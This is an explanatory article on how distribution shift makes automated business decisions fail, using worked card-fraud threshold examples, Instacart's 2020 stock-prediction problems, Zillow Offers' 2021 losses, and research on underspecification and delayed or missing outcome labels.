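# Automated decisions under distribution shift: how model errors become cascading failures in business operations

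## How a model's output becomes an action, and what distribution shift changes

An automated decision is a model output that triggers an action without a person approving that case first. Many businesses use automated decisions for routine cases, such as blocking a card payment based on a statistical model's score or changing a price based on a demand forecast. Engineers build and test the model on past data, and its performance on those data is the main reason people trust it to act. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the model receives in use. After a shift, past performance is weaker evidence that the model is reliable, but the software keeps acting on its outputs at the same speed. A cascading failure occurs when one wrong action causes faults in other systems that depend on it.

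Firms give models this authority to different degrees. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published a survey in October 2026 that asked about AI agents, meaning software that uses a model to carry out tasks. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in detail used agents to support decisions, 46% let agents act within set rules, 22% required a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% allowed broad autonomy. The regulators' 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Neither survey measures how many decisions a firm automates. A card-fraud model, for example, counts as one use even if it decides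 a million payments a day.

### One payment, from data to block

A hypothetical company processes 1,000,000 card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Under normal conditions, its fraud model blocks 0.5% of legitimate payments, or 4,995 a day, and its staff can review 6,000 blocked payments a day. If the model also caught every fraud, it would block 5,995 payments a day, only five fewer than the staff can review, and about five in six of those blocked payments would be legitimate.

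A customer tries to buy shoes online. The company's software collects the input data: the amount, the merchant, the device, the delivery address, and the number of payments on the card in the past hour. A model turns these into a score that rises with the estimated risk of fraud. The decision threshold is the score above which the system acts. This payment's score is above the threshold, so the software blocks the payment before any employee has looked at the case.

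Real systems follow much the same path. *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the payment company Stripe's documentation, describes a score from 0 to 99, where by default 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. In its sample records, a payment that scores 23 goes through, one that scores 68 goes through and joins a queue for manual review, and one that scores 92 never reaches the card network.

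A business chooses the threshold by deciding how many honest customers to turn away in order to stop a given amount of fraud. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that Stripe is retiring the single threshold on this score. Merchants instead choose a preference, such as maximum protection or maximum revenue, and Stripe adjusts the thresholds of several specialised models to match. Before a merchant changes the setting, Stripe provides an estimate of the effect on fraud and accepted payments, based on the merchant's last four months of data. The estimate is sound as long as the next month's data resembles the data from those four months.

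The block is also an input to other systems. In the invented company, one program sends the customer a warning message. Another raises the risk rating of the customer's account, which other models use. A third stores the case in the data that engineers will use to retrain the fraud model. Similarly, when a merchant refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the card and email address to the merchant's default block lists and feeds the report back into its models. A merchant can only partly undo a wrongful block. Putting the customer on an allow list prevents future blocks but does not retry the failed payment.

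The same model can either advise or act. Stripe's system can pass a payment that scores 68 to a person for review, while at 92 it blocks the payment itself. When the model only advises, the number of cases people can review limits its effect. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators check them, and their findings help to train the next version of the model. A shift in the data can fill that day's list with the wrong payments, but it can't make the list longer. Automatic blocking above a threshold has no such limit, so if scores drift upward across the board, the number of blocks rises with them. An investigator who finds the same pair of shoes in forty alerts may also guess that there is a sale on, which the blocking software has no way to do.

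### Three kinds of shift

A payment has inputs X and an outcome Y, either fraudulent or legitimate. Their joint probability factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) both define the kinds of shift by which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

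In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), does not. In July the company processes many more payments at foreign hotels than it did in March, and each one is as likely to be fraudulent as before. A model that had estimated those risks correctly would still be right. But this model had few such payments to learn from in March, so its estimates for them were poor, and the company now uses those estimates to decide far more cases.

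In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, so P(X|Y) does not change. Suppose criminals buy a large batch of stolen card numbers and use them in the usual way, and fraud rises from 1 payment in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The model's scores are now too low. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is fraudulent equal the overall odds of fraud multiplied by a factor that depends only on how typical the payment is of fraud compared with legitimate payments. The overall odds have tripled and the factor is unchanged. A payment that correctly scored 20% before the shift had odds of 1 to 4, and it now has odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The unchanged model also blocks more payments. If it catches half of all fraud, daily blocks rise from about 5,500 to about 6,500, which is more than the staff can review.

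Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, thieves who used to buy electronics might switch to small supermarket purchases. Because fraud is so rare, the overall mix of payments hardly changes, but a £30 grocery payment is now riskier than the model estimates. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a supervised model estimates. It is also the hardest to notice. Fraud is confirmed 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), and until then only a change in the inputs is detectable.

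Real events rarely fit a single category. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) mentions an online payments model that blocks too many honest buyers when an item suddenly sells well. That seems to be covariate shift, with more payments of one type. But if a burst of identical purchases used to mean fraud, and the model has no input recording that a sale is on, then the same inputs now have a new meaning, which is concept shift. The classification depends on what the model can measure. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that concept shifts are prevalent in tabular data, the rows and columns most businesses rely on, because relevant variables are missing. In image recognition, changes in the inputs dominate. A business that takes its ideas about shift from image research may therefore prepare for covariate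 shift, the easier problem, instead of concept shift.

Some shifts would happen without the fraud model, such as those caused by a sale, a holiday or a data breach at another company, but the model itself causes others. Fraudsters change their methods when one stops working, and, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes, they occasionally retry old ones to see whether the system still catches them. The model's blocks also alter the data it later learns from.

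Pinto and colleagues compare the hot-selling item with a true fraud attack, in which the model misses more fraud. Both can show up as drift before any outcomes are known, but the right responses can be opposite, because an attack calls for a lower threshold and more blocks, while a sale calls for fewer blocks. Stripe offers a control that automatically blocks additional risky payments while it detects fraud pressure on an account and relaxes once the threat has passed. Its usefulness depends on how well it can tell an attack from a sale. Many companies find out late in either case: *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which measured covariate shift in Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, observes that the fraud literature mostly diagnoses drift passively, once the error rate has gone up.

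### Instacart in March 2020

The start of the coronavirus pandemic caused a well-documented shift that originated outside the business. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sends shoppers into stores to collect what customers order online. It does not control the stock, so it uses a model to score how likely each item is to be on the shelf. When the score is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. Thresholds on the score also determine which items the app offers for sale.

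From mid-March, customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that Instacart's measure of items found in stores fell from 93% to 61%. Part of that drop came from emptier shelves. But an up-to-date model would have marked the missing items as unlikely to be in stock, the app would have hidden more of them, and shoppers would have found a larger share of what customers ordered. Two kinds of shift probably occurred together: people ordered a different mix of goods, and the same item in the same store at the same hour was less likely to be there.

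Engineers retrained the model on more recent data, using up to ten days of it instead of several weeks. They also ran its predictions every hour instead of every three hours and retuned its settings. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%, still below its starting level. Instacart later wrote that its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many new observations first, and that in the meantime the old threshold stops being the best one. The company therefore built thresholds that staff can adjust without retraining the model, separately for each retailer, location and product category.

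The wrong predictions led to a spike in cancellations of orders for out-of-stock items when shoppers' hours were scarce. Instacart also found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to come back as those whose orders had many missing items, so some of the damage probably outlasted the shortage.

This remedy would be harder to apply to card payments. Instacart's shoppers mark each item as found or not found while they are in the store, so ten days of data already include the outcomes. A fraud team that waits 30 to 180 days for confirmed outcomes would have very few in a ten-day window, and would risk discarding old fraud patterns that criminals come back to test. Moving the threshold is quicker in both businesses, but only if someone knows whether to raise or lower it.

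### What makes a failure cascade

In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes faults in others that depend on it. Engineers usually call the component that supplies an output upstream and the one that uses it downstream. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large services, defines the term more narrowly, as a failure that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". The broader definition suits automated decisions better, because a wrong account rating that reaches a lending model harms a second decision even if the error goes no further.

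A wrong output spreads in this way only if another component depends on it, no effective check stands between the two, and the error travels faster than anyone corrects it. The shoe payment can meet all three conditions. The block raises the account's risk rating, which the fraud model uses as an input. When the customer tries again a minute later, the amount and address are the same but the rating is worse, so the second attempt scores higher than the first. The software blocks it and raises the rating again. By the time a reviewer opens the case the next morning, the company's lending model may have used the rating to cut the customer's credit limit.

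Removing any one of these conditions contains the error. The company could leave unconfirmed blocks out of the rating, which removes the dependence. It could have a person confirm each block before the rating changes, though that check is effective at 5,500 blocks a day and would do little at 20,000. Or it could update ratings weekly while staff clear the queue daily, so that corrections arrive before the rating changes. Each option also makes the rating slower to react to a real thief.

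Cascades of this kind can be very hard to notice. Every component responds on time and in the right format, and the dashboards that track errors and delays look normal, but the decisions are wrong. In the other kind of cascade, a service stops working, for example when one overloaded server fails and its traffic overwhelms the rest. Google notes that this may take only a couple of minutes because the software that redistributes traffic acts so quickly. People usually notice an outage at once, but wrong decisions can continue until customers complain or outcomes come in, and a wrongly blocked payment never produces an outcome to check.

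One form can turn into the other. In August 2025, German banks blocked more than 10 billion euros in PayPal payments after flagging millions of suspicious direct debits, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, which relays a newspaper report that did not specify its sources. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* attributes the freeze to a failure in a fraud system, while PayPal described a temporary service interruption. If TechRadar's account is right, a fault in one company's screening led other companies' checks to stop payments. The banks' intervention limited the spread of suspicious debits but also delayed payments to merchants. Neither report points to distribution shift as the cause.

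The opposite conversion can happen by design. Stripe's documentation includes a sample record of a payment whose risk Stripe could not evaluate because of an error. The record lists the risk as unknown and the payment as authorised. Customers can keep buying during such a fault, but the affected payments go through without a risk score.

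## How a small change in scores becomes a large change in actions

A small increase in a payment's score can cause it to be blocked if the increase moves the score across the decision threshold. Most payments score far below the threshold, so a modest error in their scores changes nothing. But a company that processes a million payments a day has many that score just below the threshold, and the same error can cause those to be blocked.

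### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that blocking a legitimate payment (a false positive) costs the company c_FP, that letting a fraudulent one through (a false negative) costs c_FN, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud is p, blocking the payment costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and allowing it costs p × c_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p is at least

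t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrongful block costs £5 in lost profit and goodwill and a missed fraud costs £95, the threshold t is 5%. About 19 in 20 payments just above that threshold are legitimate, but blocking them still costs the company less on average than approving them.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In one example, on card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With those figures, a company should refuse a $100 payment once the risk of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

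The formula gives the right threshold only while the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of payments scored 5% are fraudulent. If the true figure has fallen to 1%, each block at the threshold costs the invented company £4.95 on average and saves 95p.

Ranking payments correctly isn't enough. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple type of model, tend to put cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such models, Elkan suggests finding a threshold by experiment. This avoids the need for calibrated scores, but the threshold still depends on each score corresponding to the same risk next month as it did in the experiment's data.

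### When every score rises

Suppose the raw scores of legitimate payments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If 0.5% of them exceed the threshold, the threshold lies 2.58 standard deviations above the average. On a public holiday, customers make more payments per hour than usual, which raises every score by half a standard deviation. The threshold is now only 2.08 standard deviations above the new average, and about 1.9% of legitimate payments exceed it. Wrongful blocks rise from 5,000 to about 19,000 per million legitimate payments.

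| Rise in scores (standard deviations) | Legitimate payments blocked | Wrongful blocks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 4,995 |
| 0.1 | 0.66% | about 6,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | about 18,900 |
| 1 | 5.8% | about 57,500 |

A rise in scores of a tenth of a standard deviation produces more wrongful blocks than the staff can review. At half a standard deviation, the extra wrongful blocks cost about £70,000 a day. The model also catches more fraud when scores rise, but the savings don't cover this cost. If it previously caught half of the 1,000 daily frauds, catching all the others would save at most £47,500 a day.

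The increase is so steep because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, leaving far more payments just below the threshold than above it. A stricter threshold makes the system act less often but makes the proportional increase larger. If 10% of legitimate cases normally exceed the threshold, the same half-deviation rise in scores takes the figure to about 22%, a little more than double. If only 0.1% normally exceed it, the figure rises to nearly 0.5%, almost five times as many.

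These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. With an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly, the same rise would increase wrongful blocks by about 65%, to roughly 8,200 a day. A company can check its own exposure by counting how many recent payments scored just below the threshold.

Scores can also drift downwards. A fall of half a standard deviation would reduce wrongful blocks to about 1,000 a day, and customers would have less to complain about, but more fraud would get through. The company might not find out until cardholders reported it.

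### When fraud becomes rarer

Label shift can make blocking sales less worthwhile without increasing the number of blocked sales. Suppose 1% of the company's gift-card sales are fraudulent, and the model's scores for these sales are calibrated to that rate. The police then arrest a gang, and the rate falls to 0.25%, but the model's scores don't change.

The overall odds of fraud, and with them the odds for each payment, have fallen to about a quarter of what they were. A payment that scores 50% used to have even odds of being fraudulent, and now has odds of about 1 to 4, a probability of about 20%. A payment that scores 5%, the threshold for blocking, now has a true risk of about 1.3%. To block only payments with a true risk of 5% or more, the company would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 17.5%.

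Suppose the model catches half of gift-card fraud and blocks 0.5% of legitimate gift-card payments. When 1% of these payments were fraudulent, it blocked 500 fraudulent and 495 legitimate payments out of every 100,000. Now that fraud has fallen to 0.25%, it blocks 125 fraudulent and 499 legitimate ones. The share of blocked payments that are fraudulent has dropped from half to a fifth, though the fall of more than a third in total blocks may look like an improvement on a dashboard.

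Even the best possible classifier, calibrated on its original data, can need a correction after label shift, as an example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows. If the company knows the new rate of positive cases, it can correct each score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Elkan proved an equivalent formula and remarked that it lets a model trained on one population be used on another.

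The company has to estimate the new rate because confirmed fraud reports take months to arrive. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is one of several works on how to do this after a model is in use. The correction also does not fix the model's other mistakes. It shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in log-odds stays the same size, although the resulting error in the probability may grow or shrink.

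The method also assumes that the shift is label shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that label shift does not change the model's ability to rank cases. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. If the AUC has changed, something other than the fraud rate has changed too, and multiplying all the odds by one number will not restore calibration.

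### Choosing the option that looks best

Many automated systems have no threshold and choose the option with the highest estimate, such as the product with the largest forecast profit. Choosing this way causes a problem even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a purchasing system estimates the profit on ten products whose true profits are equal. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The system picks the product with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose profit it has overestimated. On average, the chosen estimate is about 1.54σ too high. With three products the figure is 0.85σ, and with a hundred it is about 2.5σ, so the average overestimate grows with the number of products compared.

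Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that people who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. If a distribution shift doubles σ, the expected disappointment from choosing among ten equally good products also doubles. The company loses money when it relies on the inflated figure, for example by ordering too much stock or overpaying the supplier. The choice of product does no harm here, since all ten are equally good.

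When the options' true values differ, the option with the highest estimate is more likely to be a good one. In a correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If the true values of ten options are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, the winner is overestimated by about 1.54σ² / √(σ² + τ²) on average. This overestimate grows faster than the errors do. When σ and τ are equal, it is 1.09σ, and a shift that then doubles the errors makes it about two and a half times as large.

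The standard remedy is to move every estimate towards the average, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. When σ and τ are equal, each estimate should move halfway to the average. The corrected estimates are calibrated, so products with a corrected forecast of £10,000 earn £10,000 on average, even among those the system picks.

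But the right correction depends on the size of the errors. If a shift doubles the errors, each estimate should keep only a fifth of its distance from the average. A system that still keeps half will again overestimate the options it chooses.

### When the other side chooses

When a company makes offers to the public, the recipients decide which ones become purchases. Suppose a company offers to buy a thousand homes at prices set by a model. Most owners who are offered too little will refuse and most who are offered too much will accept, so the homes it buys will disproportionately be ones the model overvalued. Economists call this adverse selection.

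Owners also know things the model doesn't, such as what the neighbours are like and whether the house has damp. Mind Matters' *Zillow's House-Flipping Misadventure* (2021) argues that people know more about their homes and neighbourhoods than an algorithm could. In The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, the property economist Sam Chandan says that a system may record three bedrooms but not whether their layout makes sense.

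Suppose that out of every ten owners, only the one with the most generous offer accepts. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 3% of a home's value, the company pays about 4.6% more than it meant to for the homes it buys. Some owners accept for the speed and certainty of a quick sale, so a real company would probably overpay by less. It can also lower all its offers to compensate, but it has to know how large its errors are to choose the right reduction.

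When the model's errors affect the whole market, they also change how many homes the company buys. Few owners accept offers that are too low, but many accept offers that are too high, so the company makes most of its purchases when it is overpaying.

### Zillow Offers in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an early ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a suit by investors, gives the investors' account of the process. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic valuation of a home. Other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers without the expert in some markets, which brought the process closer to full automation.

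On a call with investors, Zillow (2021) explained that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It aimed for an average result within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of breaking even. Suppose a model forecasts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month for four months, but they rise by only 0.5% a month. The model will overestimate the selling price by about 400 basis points, twice that margin, even though prices never fell.

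In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 576 basis points on the homes it sold, well above its target. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said the company's forecasts had not kept up with the rapid rise in prices. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year, and Zillow found that it had paid too much for homes. This appears to have been concept shift, because a home with the same recorded features now had a different future price.

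Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also wrote down its unsold homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's letter to shareholders, in which Zillow wrote that its forecasts had been wrong "in both directions". Zillow reported a swing of about 1,200 basis points in the letter, from a profit in the second quarter to an expected loss of 500 to 700 basis points in the fourth.

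Sales figures were a late and misleading measure of these losses. According to a financial filing by Zillow (2021), the company still made an average of $7,081 after interest on each home it sold in the third quarter. It had held those homes for an average of 74 days. At the end of September it had another 9,790 unsold homes, which it had held for an average of 44 days. Zillow had bought most of the sold homes in the spring and early summer, while the homes it had overpaid for had yet to be renovated or sold.

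Zillow paused new purchases in October, but this could not end its losses because it had already signed contracts for many homes and still had to buy them. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on those homes. This forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. Resale prices were better than expected, and fourth-quarter write-downs came to $93 million (Zillow, 2022). Zillow lost an average of 619 basis points before interest on the homes it sold that quarter. For the whole of 2021, the division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

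### How much of the loss came from the model

Zillow's public explanation was that home prices had been too hard to predict, but the investors suing it describe a different cause. They allege that in early 2021 the model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it fell behind its home-buying targets. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which added a fixed increase, or overlay, to the prices set by the algorithm and pricing analysts. The U.S. District Court's 2022 ruling gives the alleged average increase as 400 to 800 basis points between about June and August 2021. A later ruling, reprinted in an appendix that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, describes increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

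These are allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage of the case. But Zillow argued on appeal that it did not reveal the overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, which suggests that their existence is not in dispute, though their size and effect may be.

If the alleged figures are roughly right, the overlays could account for most of the loss. Zillow lost 619 basis points on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter. If it had paid 400 to 800 basis points less for them, its result would have been between a loss of about 220 basis points and a profit of about 180, which is close to its target range. This comparison is rough because Zillow would have bought fewer and different homes if it had offered less. It may also have bought some of the homes when the overlays were not in effect.

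Even on the investors' account, the model contributed to the problem, because its low forecasts in the spring gave managers a reason to raise the offers. This overlay corrected a real error at the time, but it stayed in place as the market slowed and then added to the overpayment. It was as automatic as the model's own prices, since it applied across all markets and did not respond to new data.

The investors also allege that the high prices led Zillow to save money by cutting the amount of renovation work and the rates it paid contractors. They say contractors then began to turn the work down, a backlog of unfinished homes built up, and Zillow had to hold homes for longer while price growth slowed. If so, the failure cascaded through people's decisions as well as software. Zillow attributed the backlog to shortages of labour and supplies, and on the investor call it also admitted that it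 had overestimated how quickly it could expand.

Fortune (2021) described other evidence that Zillow overpaid, from a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and listed for sale. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied growth of 27% a year since each home's previous sale, compared with a market average of 6% a year. The market figure covers five years, including several before the boom, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It also doesn't separate the model's price from the amount managers added.

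Across all the companies that bought homes this way, the median markup from purchase price to sale price fell from 6.7% in the second quarter of 2021 to 1.8% in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. In several cities the typical home sold at a loss. So part of Zillow's trouble came from a change that also affected its rivals. But Zillow bought more than a third of the 27,244 homes these companies acquired in the third quarter, so its own results may have pulled the median down.

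The Wall Street Journal reported that two rival companies had record revenues but net losses in the third quarter. Those losses do not show whether the rivals overpaid for homes, because a growing company can profit on each sale and still lose money on staff and marketing. Both companies stayed in the business when Zillow left, which is evidence against the idea that the market had become impossible to price, but not against the idea that Zillow's model priced it badly.

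Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the investor call that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He said it was leaving the home-buying business because, to be consistently profitable, the business would have to grow to perhaps 10 or 20 times its size, and an error like the one in 2021 could then endanger the whole company.

The evidence suggests that the model's slow response to the market started the trouble and that the managers' overlays greatly enlarged the loss. Dividing the blame more firmly would require comparing the model's original price with Zillow's final offer for each home. The investors' case may make those figures public. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

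## Why testing cannot settle how a model will behave after a shift

Zillow's profit in the second quarter of 2021 was good evidence about its pricing only while the market resembled that quarter. A held-out test has the same limitation. Engineers set aside some of the data they collected for training, run the finished model on it and count the mistakes. This estimates well how often the model will be wrong on more data from the same source, but two models with equal scores can behave very differently after a shift.

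### Models that tie on the test

In the invented company's past data, most fraudulent payments came from a new device and went to a new delivery address, and the two signals rarely occurred separately. One fraud model might learn to rely on the device, and another on the address. On held-out data, both would catch the same frauds and block the same 0.5% of legitimate payments. In December, many customers use their own phones to send presents to relatives, so an extra 3% of legitimate payments go from a familiar device to a new address. The first model still blocks about 5,000 legitimate payments a day, while the second blocks about 35,000.

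A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

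The average fell because the shift made every copy less accurate, as shifts ordinarily do. The wider spread between copies is the sign of underspecification, and its size depended on the kind of shift. When the photographs differed only in brightness, the standard deviation was just 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary test photographs of the same kinds of object. Picking the copy with the best test score would not have helped, because test scores had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered photographs.

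D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model closer to a business system, which used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions, whose held-out scores all fell between 34.6 and 36.6 on the same scale. They then moved the time stamps in the test records by a few hours and removed laboratory results that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The versions did worse, and their scores spread further apart. In each of two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes pushed many risk scores across the decision threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

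One version trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out test. Engineers can therefore sometimes prevent a bad behaviour without lowering measured accuracy, if they know which signal is unreliable. They can also run stress tests, which measure a model on data altered to imitate an expected shift. But D'Amour and colleagues found that results on one stress test were often a poor guide to results on another, and that they apply only to the trained model tested, not to the method that produced it. A company that retrains its fraud model every week would have to repeat its stress tests each time.

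Later work has found similar disagreement without any shift. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a "Rashomon set" as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared models that differed only in their random elements and found that for up to about half of cases, at least one model of similar accuracy gave a conflicting answer. Other properties vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs where small changes provably won't alter a model's answer. Across ten random seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points.

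Variation between random seeds makes it harder to decide whether to replace one model with another. A new fraud model may outperform the old one because its method is better or because its seed happened to produce a good result. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that calling one model better requires more evidence when this variation is taken into account.

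In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose three ways to make equally good models agree more often: correcting labels that no good model can predict, fixing biases in the region around a case, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree in that region. These methods make individual decisions less arbitrary, but they rely on existing labelled data. They would not distinguish between the company's two fraud models, which already agree on almost everything in those data.

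*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that good models remain among the best available after a small enough covariate shift. For example, by the theorem's formula, a model within 1 percentage point of the lowest achievable error stays within 2 points of it if one type of payment grows from 10% of the total to about 10.3%. Larger shifts may also be harmless, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also compares a model only with the best alternative, and both may have become worse.

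A shift often does only modest damage in practice. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several recent models that learn from many tables before making predictions on a new one. On three datasets, including one on home-equity credit, every model did worse after a shift, but the drop in score ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. A company could go through several shifts of this size without trouble and still learn little about how its model would handle a larger one.

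### What "unpredictable" means

A fraud model normally gives the same payment the same score every time, so engineers can work out exactly how many of last December's payments it would have blocked. But the test results are compatible with several behaviours after a shift, because the company doesn't know which payments will arrive. Even once they arrive, it doesn't know which are fraudulent.

More data can settle the question, but the kind needed varies. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) distinguishes three situations, assuming that at least one available way of representing the data works both before and after the shift. Sometimes the old data are enough. If the company's records had contained plenty of presents sent from familiar devices, the held-out test would have revealed the address model's errors. In other cases, unlabelled new data are enough. If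 a software update made every address look unlike any in the old data, the company could see that the address signal no longer worked. The December payments are the hard case, because both signals look normal but point to different answers. Only labelled payments can show which signal to trust, though a fairly small number may be enough.

The company can at least find out where the answer is in doubt by training several models, running them all on the December payments and counting how often they disagree. This requires no confirmed outcomes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) builds on a similar measure, self-consistency, which is how stable a prediction is across models trained in the same way on different samples of equal size. If the models rarely disagree, however, that is only weak reassurance, because they may all have learned the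 same mistake.

A model's own confidence is also a poor guide to how it will behave after a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, tested a standard correction, temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled data. For one model on heavily clouded images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The correction used only clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. Combining several models helped somewhat, and a different type of final layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but neither made confidence match accuracy.

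### What the company cannot observe once the model acts

The company also can't quickly measure the model's errors after release, in part because fraud takes 30 to 180 days to confirm. It processes at least 30 million payments before it can count the errors in the first day's decisions. Similarly, a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns about a default months after making the loan.

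The outcomes that arrive first can also mislead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used a dataset of finished loans and excluded the most recent months, because a new loan could be in the dataset only if it had ended early. A lender that judged its latest model by finished loans would miss most of the borrowers who were repaying on schedule.

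Waiting longer doesn't help with selective labels, which are outcomes that are missing because of the decision itself. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two forms of the problem. In one, the outcome exists but nobody records it. For example, a blocked payment came from either the cardholder or a thief, but the company may never find out which. In the other, the outcome never happens, as when an applicant is denied a loan and so can neither repay it nor default.

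Without further checks, the company can't tell how many of the payments its fraud model blocked were honest. Suppose the model blocks 5,495 payments a day and cardholders later report 500 frauds among the payments it allowed. Anywhere from none to all of the blocked payments could be fraudulent, so the model could be catching anywhere from 0% to 92% of frauds.

Reviewers can fill much of this gap by contacting customers, as long as they can keep up. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, reviewers can check fewer than a third of the blocked payments, so the company finds a smaller share of its mistakes just as it makes more of them. If reviewers start with the most suspicious payments, the ones they check will also make the model look more accurate than it is.

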